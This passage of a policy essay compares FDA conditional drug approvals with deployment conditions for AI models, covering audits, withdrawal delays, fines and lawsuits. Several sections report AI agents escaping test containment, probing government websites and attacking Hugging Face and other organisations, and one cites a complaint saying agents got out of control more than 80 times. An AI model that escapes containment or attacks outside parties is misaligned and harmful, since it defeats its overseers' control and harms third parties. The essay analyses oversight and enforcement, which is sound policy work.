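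The two sides disagree partly about the chance of getting caught. If breaking a condition would save a company $10 million and an audit has a 20% chance of detecting it, the penalty has to exceed $50 million to make cheating unprofitable. If random proofs raise the chance to 95%, a penalty of $10.6 million is enough. Technical checks therefore make ordinary penalties more effective. At least for models of Sable's size, they are already cheap enough to use for spot-checking which model is running, so there is little reason to accept a company's word on that for much longer.

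The case for auditors is stronger when the claim is about a rate. A grader, a random sample and a person reading a few dozen flagged conversations a week are all available today, and banning conditions that depend on them would discard a workable check because it is imperfect. An audit that can miss fraud isn't good enough where a single concealed failure could be catastrophic, which is another reason to require safeguards that regulators can inspect before release.

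### A trial with planted breaches

A developer and a regulator could test these judgements directly. Over 40 weeks, a referee would secretly arrange a breach in 20 weeks chosen at random. In some, the company would send 1% of requests to the previous version of its model. In others, it would change the system prompt, double the number of bad conversations in the logs by adding invented ones, or delete real ones before the auditor drew the sample. The referee could arrange all of these breaches without harming users.

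One team would use only attestations, proofs and queries. Another would have the same access as auditors in a second-level audit, including the logs. Each week, both teams would state whether the company had kept the condition. In half of the breaches, the company's staff would try to hide what they had done and receive a bonus if they succeeded, because auditors who can find accidental breaches may still miss deliberate ones.

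If the auditors caught all 20 breaches, their true miss rate would probably be below 14%, and regulators could write limits on rates with some confidence. If they caught the careless breaches but missed the hidden ones, those who want only machine-checkable conditions would have the better case, at least for companies with a strong reason to cheat. The trial should also count false accusations in the 20 clean weeks, because an auditor who raised the alarm every week would catch every breach.

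## Whether conditions are kept and enforced

Catching a breach achieves little unless somebody acts on it. Drug regulators have had experience of this since 1992, when companies began selling medicines on the promise of a later trial. California's AI disclosure law, by contrast, has been in force for less than a year, and the European Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026.

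### What became of 291 conditional approvals

*Trends and Postmarketing Outcomes of Accelerated Approvals* (2026), a poster by the consultancy Precision AQ, covers 291 accelerated approvals that the FDA granted between 1992 and 2025. Companies have confirmed the drug's benefit for 60% of them and are still working to confirm it for 26%. The other 14% are no longer in force. If the pending approvals are excluded, companies confirmed the benefit for about four in five.

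The median wait for full approval fell from 46 months for drugs first approved before 2015 to 34 months for later ones. Part of that drop occurs because the figures include only drugs that have already received full approval. If two drugs were first approved in January 2023, and one needs a two-year trial and the other a five-year trial, the drug with the shorter trial is already counted, but the other can't be until 2028. Drugs first approved since 2021 and still pending are on course for a median of 47 months, so the median for recent years will probably rise as they finish.

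Public records give reasons for 37 of the withdrawals. In 20 of these cases the trial failed to show a benefit, and in ten the company never ran one. Safety was a factor in only six. Manufacturers gave up 34 of the 37 approvals without an appeal once the FDA recommended withdrawal.

The FDA's figures cover all postmarketing requirements, not only those for accelerated approvals. In fiscal 2024, 1,147 of 1,636 open requirements (70%) were on schedule (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA finds most postmarketing requirements, commitments progressing on schedule*). That figure makes compliance look better than it is, because a requirement counts as on schedule until the company misses a date, and many new ones have no date to miss yet. Older requirements are more informative. Of the 316 that the FDA imposed in fiscal 2018, companies had fulfilled 35% by the end of fiscal 2024 and were behind schedule on 24%.

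Companies had fulfilled 69% of the 100 voluntary study commitments they made in 2018. This is weak evidence that voluntary promises work better than legal requirements, because the compulsory studies include trials in children and investigations of serious risks, and companies probably volunteer for easier work.

Companies don't reliably submit even their progress reports, which cost far less than trials. They owed the FDA 750 annual reports in fiscal 2024, and about one in seven did not arrive that year. An AI regulator therefore shouldn't assume that developers will meet a reporting requirement just because it is cheap.

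Dardouri and DiStefano, in *The Scale of Prolonged Uncertainty*, found from the FDA's database that 24 requirements for confirmatory evidence on accelerated approvals were overdue on 1 January 2026. Half were less than about five months late, but seven were more than a year late, one of them by almost five years. The number of patients eligible for each drug ranged from about 334 for a treatment for a rare cancer to between 33,700 and 36,500 for a lung cancer drug. The number taking each drug may be much smaller.

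### What "confirmed" can hide

Suppose the FDA approves a lung cancer drug because it shrinks tumours. The company then runs a larger trial and finds that progression-free survival, the time until the disease worsens or the patient dies, is eight months on the drug and five on the standard treatment (both figures are invented). The FDA may grant full approval based on this result. But progression-free survival, like tumour shrinkage, is often a surrogate endpoint, so the company has confirmed one surrogate with another, and patients may live no longer than before.

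Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond (2026), in *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway*, cite an analysis of cancer drugs that won accelerated approval on progression-free survival between 2013 and 2017 and later converted to full approval. A third of these drugs had failed to show any improvement in overall survival or quality of life. Some may still help, because patients in the comparison group often switch to the new drug when their disease worsens, which narrows any difference in survival. In other cases, side effects cancel out the benefit.

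A company can also get full approval after a failed trial. Elevidys, a gene therapy for a muscle-wasting disease, missed the main goal of its confirmatory trial. Treated children improved by 2.6 points on a 34-point movement scale and untreated children by 1.9, a difference that chance could explain. The FDA nevertheless fully approved it for children who could still walk, because parents and patient groups valued gains on some secondary measures, such as how quickly the children could stand up.

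An AI developer could "confirm" a good score on difficult prompts with a good result in a deployment simulation, but both are tests, and neither establishes how often the released model misbehaves. Before release, the parties should choose which live measurement will count as confirmation and name it in the deployment condition.

### Makena, from 2011 to 2023

Makena, a weekly injection for pregnant women who had previously given birth prematurely, is the usual example of how long a product can stay on sale after the evidence no longer supports it.

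| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2011 | The FDA grants accelerated approval. In a trial of 463 women, about 37% of those on the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, against 55% on placebo. A confirmatory trial is already under way. |
| March 2019 | The manufacturer announces that the confirmatory trial of about 1,700 women has failed. About 11% of both groups gave birth before 35 weeks, and the babies were no healthier. |
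| October 2019 | The FDA's advisers vote 9 to 7 for withdrawal. |
| October 2020 | The FDA's drug centre proposes withdrawal, and the manufacturer asks for a hearing. |
| August 2021 | The FDA agrees to hold one. |
| October 2022 | After a three-day hearing, the advisers vote 14 to 1 against leaving the drug on the market. |
| March 2023 | Covis, by then the owner, offers to withdraw the drug but wants time to wind down sales. |
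| April 2023 | The FDA withdraws approval with immediate effect. |

The trial took so long partly because American women could already get Makena from their doctors. Roughly three-quarters of the participants came from other countries, and the women in the trial were at lower risk than many American patients. The drug's defenders could point to this difference when the trial failed. Makena was also the only approved drug for its purpose, and several advisers in 2019 did not want to remove it when they had nothing else to offer.

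The FDA proposed withdrawal 19 months after the failure, and the formal process took another 30 months. Deciding whether to hold a hearing took about ten of those months, getting to the hearing took 14, and the final decision took six. The manufacturer was allowed to contest the proposal and could keep selling the drug throughout.

Users can make it hard to withdraw a popular model. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people objected that the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. No regulator was involved, but one that ordered the removal of a popular model would face the same complaints and perhaps a lawsuit.

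### The 2022 reform so far

In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA the power to withdraw accelerated approvals faster. Kaltenboeck and colleagues explain that companies have contested only three proposed withdrawals, one of them after the reform. Withdrawing Avastin as a breast cancer treatment took 11 months and withdrawing Makena took 30, both under the old rules. Withdrawing Pepaxto, a blood cancer drug, took seven months under the new rules.

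Seven months is encouraging, but Pepaxto was an easy case. Its manufacturer had stopped selling it in the United States in October 2021, almost two years before the FDA proposed withdrawal, so few patients stood to lose it and the company had no current US sales to protect. The reform also doesn't shorten the time an agency takes to decide to act. The FDA warned doctors about the failed Pepaxto trial in July 2021 but did not propose withdrawal until July 2023.

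Withdrawals of cancer approvals have risen from six between 1999 and 2021 to 25 since. However, the FDA began reviewing doubtful cancer approvals in 2021, before Congress acted, so not all of the increase is due to the reform.

Drug companies and insurers both welcomed the power to require that the confirmatory trial be under way before approval. This finding comes from 15 interviews, not from a comparison of trial results. Makena's trial was under way when the drug was approved and still took eight more years, so an early start isn't enough without enrolment targets and a deadline. USC Schaeffer Center's *Enhance the Accelerated Approval Pathway* warns that the rule could delay useful drugs if companies have to finish more work before selling them.

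The FDA can also make exceptions. In September 2025 it approved Forzinity, for a disease that affects fewer than 150 living Americans, but did not require the company to start enrolling patients in the confirmatory trial until early 2026. The agency also doesn't have to use its powers to act faster. When the confirmatory evidence for a liver drug called Ocaliva fell short in 2024, the FDA refused full approval but left the drug on sale while it considered more data. In 2025, after finding further safety problems, it asked the company to withdraw the drug.

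The fairest test would compare drugs the same number of years after approval. In 2028, for example, analysts could compare the share of 2023 approvals that had been confirmed or withdrawn within five years with the same share for 2017 approvals. Until then, the evidence supports only the claim that the last stage of a withdrawal can now be quicker.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026 is the best recent example of a company acting on a threshold it had set in advance. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 7 August the company announced it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in Astra, then an unreleased model, and was pausing some work and slowing the model down. OpenAI's safety framework requires safeguards during development for models at that level. The company did not confirm that Astra had reached it until 1 September,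 so it acted before it was certain, as Anthropic had in May 2025.

On 18 August, OpenAI announced a pause in frontier training and moved resources to safety work, according to Heath (2026) in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. Axios described the pause as covering some reinforcement learning for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published the same day, cites both Astra's abilities and the July attack on Hugging Face as reasons. It is impossible to know whether OpenAI would have done as much if Astra had crossed the threshold but the attack had not happened.

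OpenAI improved the security of its tests after the Hugging Face attack, but agents escaped again on the weekend of 19 and 20 September (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time*). In the second pause, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models on 20 September and resumed on 1 October. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* links the pause to agents that had behaved unexpectedly on government websites. By November, OpenAI was also using its strongest models to test the containment continually.

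OpenAI alone decided when to stop and when to restart. The August upgrades proved inadequate within weeks of the restart. A deployment condition, or a similar rule for training, would have required OpenAI to pass a stated containment test before restarting, and an outsider to confirm the result. The outsider might also have missed the gap, but OpenAI would not have been the only one checking its repairs.

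### An alleged breach of a written promise

In September the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, California's AI safety law, at least three times (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). In May OpenAI had published the framework that the law requires, in which it promised to assess each new model for four kinds of risk, including loss of control, and give each a tier from one to three. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers in their system cards.

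OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it regards as the foundation of its approach. But the Midas Project points out that this framework has no assessment for loss of control. A court might have to decide whether OpenAI promised to publish the tiers or only to assign them. If it had assigned them privately, it could show the attorney general the documents.

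This is the only case here in which somebody alleges a specific breach of a framework that a disclosure law makes binding. The allegation is also unusually easy to check, because anyone can read the framework and the system cards without access to logs or models. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so OpenAI would owe at most $3 million if a court counted one violation per release, or $12 million if it counted one per missing tier.

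No authority appears to have imposed a penalty under any of the AI disclosure laws by early December 2026. The New York and Illinois duties don't begin until January 2027. In California, the lack of a fine could mean that officials think OpenAI complied, that they are still investigating, or that they had more serious matters to pursue.

### Lawsuits under older laws

The California Attorney General's Office sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack. The first page of its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The state argues that OpenAI told the public its experiments were strictly controlled while removing safeguards from dangerous models and ignoring signs that agents were escaping. It alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and that OpenAI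 learned of it only when Hugging Face contacted the company.

According to the complaint, OpenAI has also admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. SB 53 defines an incident narrowly, so OpenAI may have had no duty to report most of these events when they happened. The state accuses OpenAI of stonewalling and of answering subpoenas mainly with public material and redacted messages.

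Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that California wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make the company give up profits. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified, and points to the technical reports and new safeguards it has produced since July. No court has ruled on the allegations.

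The complaint accuses OpenAI of ignoring its own internal policies, but written promises matter to the case mainly as evidence that the company misled people. A court has to decide what counted as adequate care in a field with few settled standards, which could take years. It can't just compare a measured rate with a limit and order the action that the condition prescribes.

At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over ChatGPT, mostly about harm to children, dangerous medical advice and encouragement of violence or suicide. Florida, which filed its case on 1 June, alleges that the company released the chatbot while hiding serious risks and suppressing internal warnings (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). Its legal grounds include deceptive trade practices, negligence and public nuisance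 (PPC Land, 2026). These suits are closer than California's to the subject of deployment conditions because they concern a product in use. But they too rely on general duties, and the states filed them after the alleged harm had occurred.

### The European Commission's inquiries

The EU's rules on AI are more specific, but the Commission has not yet opened a formal case against OpenAI or Anthropic. It sent both companies requests for information in October, after their agents had attacked outside organisations during tests. By December it was still assessing the replies. Formal proceedings could open that month or be delayed until January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

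When the incidents happened, developers already had a duty to assess and reduce risk, and the Commission would be enforcing that duty. It is more definite than a public nuisance claim, but the Act sets no maximum number of escapes and no deadline for stopping tests after one. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers also dispute whether the Act's research exemption covers incidents like these. Officials may argue that poor risk assessment during internal research itself breaches the duty. If that argument fails, EU law could require developers to take more care with a chatbot on sale than with a far more dangerous model in training.

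### Sanctions and the reward for delay

An authority can fine a company, suspend its product or withdraw the product, and customers can also punish the company. These sanctions differ most in how quickly they stop the company from profiting from a breach.

| Sanction | Usual speed | Effect on the profit from delay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | Months or years | Takes back part of it | A large company may treat it as a cost |
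| Suspension | Hours or days | Stops it at once | Users lose the product if the alarm is false |
| Withdrawal | 7 to 30 months in contested drug cases | Stops it late | Regulators hesitate to use it |
| Loss of reputation | Days | Depends on customers | Works only if people hear about the breach |

Most of the available fines are small compared with the money at stake. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, which a company with $10 billion in annual sales earns in less than an hour. The EU's cap is 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or about 11 days' sales. A fine that size would hurt, but a company could rationally risk it to keep a leading model on sale for an extra three months.

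Older laws may carry larger penalties. Florida, for example, seeks up to $10,000 per violation. If a court counted 100,000 misled users as separate violations, the maximum penalty would be $1 billion. But the court could also award far less. Because nobody can predict the penalty, it gives a company little guidance on whether to delay a release by two weeks.

Whether a company can keep selling its product during an appeal may matter more than the size of the fine. Suppose a drug earns its maker $20 million a month and an appeal takes 30 months. If sales can continue, the company earns $600 million by appealing, even if it is certain to lose. If sales must stop, it has a reason to seek a quick hearing. A condition on an AI model could similarly require the developer to restore the previous model before contesting the decision. This is easier than halting sales of a drug, because the older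 model usually still exists and most users can return to it within a day.

Suspending first has drawbacks, and regulators can get it wrong. After several Elevidys patients died of liver failure, the FDA skipped the usual steps for withdrawal and demanded that the manufacturer stop shipping the drug. Families protested, and the agency soon allowed treatment to resume for patients who could still walk. An AI developer should get a quick hearing after a suspension. The previous model should also be safe enough to go back to, unlike the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI restored in April 2025.

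Regulators could also make finishing the work more profitable. In 2023 the agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance scheme for older Americans, said it was developing a way to pay less for accelerated approval drugs until companies produced the confirmatory evidence. The Schaeffer Center accepts that this could encourage companies to finish their trials, but fears it would restrict patients' access and discourage companies from using accelerated approval. A usage cap on an AI model gives the developer a similar incentive, because the developer can't expand the model's use until it produces the evidence.

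### Whether imperfect enforcement is worth having

Supporters of imperfect conditions can point out that most companies comply without a fight. The FDA has had to defend only three proposed withdrawals in more than thirty years. In the other cases the threat of withdrawal was enough, perhaps because companies need the agency's goodwill for their next drug. Many conditions also gave doctors trial results they would not otherwise have had, even if the results came late. OpenAI's August slowdown suggests that a threshold can affect a company's behaviour even when no fine backs it.

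Weak laws may also lead to better ones. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state to strengthen it after the July attack. This fits Singer, Ziosi and colleagues' argument for learning from a first law before writing stricter ones. If California had insisted on reliable enforcement from the start, it might have had no law to strengthen.

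The opposing argument is that an unenforced condition can be worse than none, because people rely on it. A doctor may prescribe a conditionally approved drug believing that someone is making sure the required trial happens. Exondys 51, a drug for the same disease as Elevidys, won accelerated approval in 2016. It raised the missing protein to less than 1% of the normal level, though senior FDA staff had thought at least 10% was needed. Its manufacturer has missed the deadline for confirmatory data and still sells the drug. Families might have made different choices, or joined other trials, if approval had not made the drug seem more credible.

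A hospital may cut back its own checks on an AI model if it reads that the developer will withdraw the model above a certain error rate. If nobody enforces that limit, patients are less protected than if the developer had promised nothing. Careful developers also lose out, because they pay for compliance while competitors that don't comply get the same public trust.

The drug record favours keeping imperfect conditions, but it comes from the FDA, which can remove a product from the market and has thousands of staff. Even so, a quarter of the 2018 requirements had fallen behind schedule. AI regulators have no comparable record, and California has yet to publicly resolve even the allegation about missing risk tiers, which it could check largely by reading a few documents. Regulators could easily reduce the harm from misplaced trust by publishing the status of each condition. The FDA now requires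 drug labels to describe the remaining uncertainty about a conditional approval's benefits. A model's product page could similarly list each condition, the date of the last check and whether anything is overdue.

### Records that would decide the matter

OpenAI and Anthropic each have a framework that state law makes binding and a separate voluntary policy. Researchers could list every dated, checkable promise in both documents and record which ones each company keeps. If a company kept 45 of 50 binding promises and 35 of 50 voluntary ones, a gap that large would arise by chance only about once in 80 times, so it would be good evidence that even a weakly enforced law changes conduct.

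Any comparison of binding and non-binding promises would have to use promises of similar difficulty, because companies may leave their harder promises out of binding documents. The most useful cases would be promises that a company moves between a binding and a non-binding document without changing the wording.

Regulators would also need to publish how they handle complaints. For each alleged breach, they could list the dates of the complaint, the decision and any change the company made, along with the reason for the decision. A convincing explanation for not fining a company would be more reassuring than no answer. If most credible complaints were still open after a year, the critics' case would be much stronger, especially where public documents showed the breach.

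To find out whether conditions mislead customers, researchers could ask hospitals, banks and other customers which limits they believe somebody is checking, then compare the answers with what auditors check. They should also ask whether customers dropped any precautions because of those beliefs. If many had, unenforced conditions would be doing harm. If customers had mostly ignored the conditions, critics would be wrong about misplaced trust, but supporters would have to explain how public promises put any pressure on AI companies.
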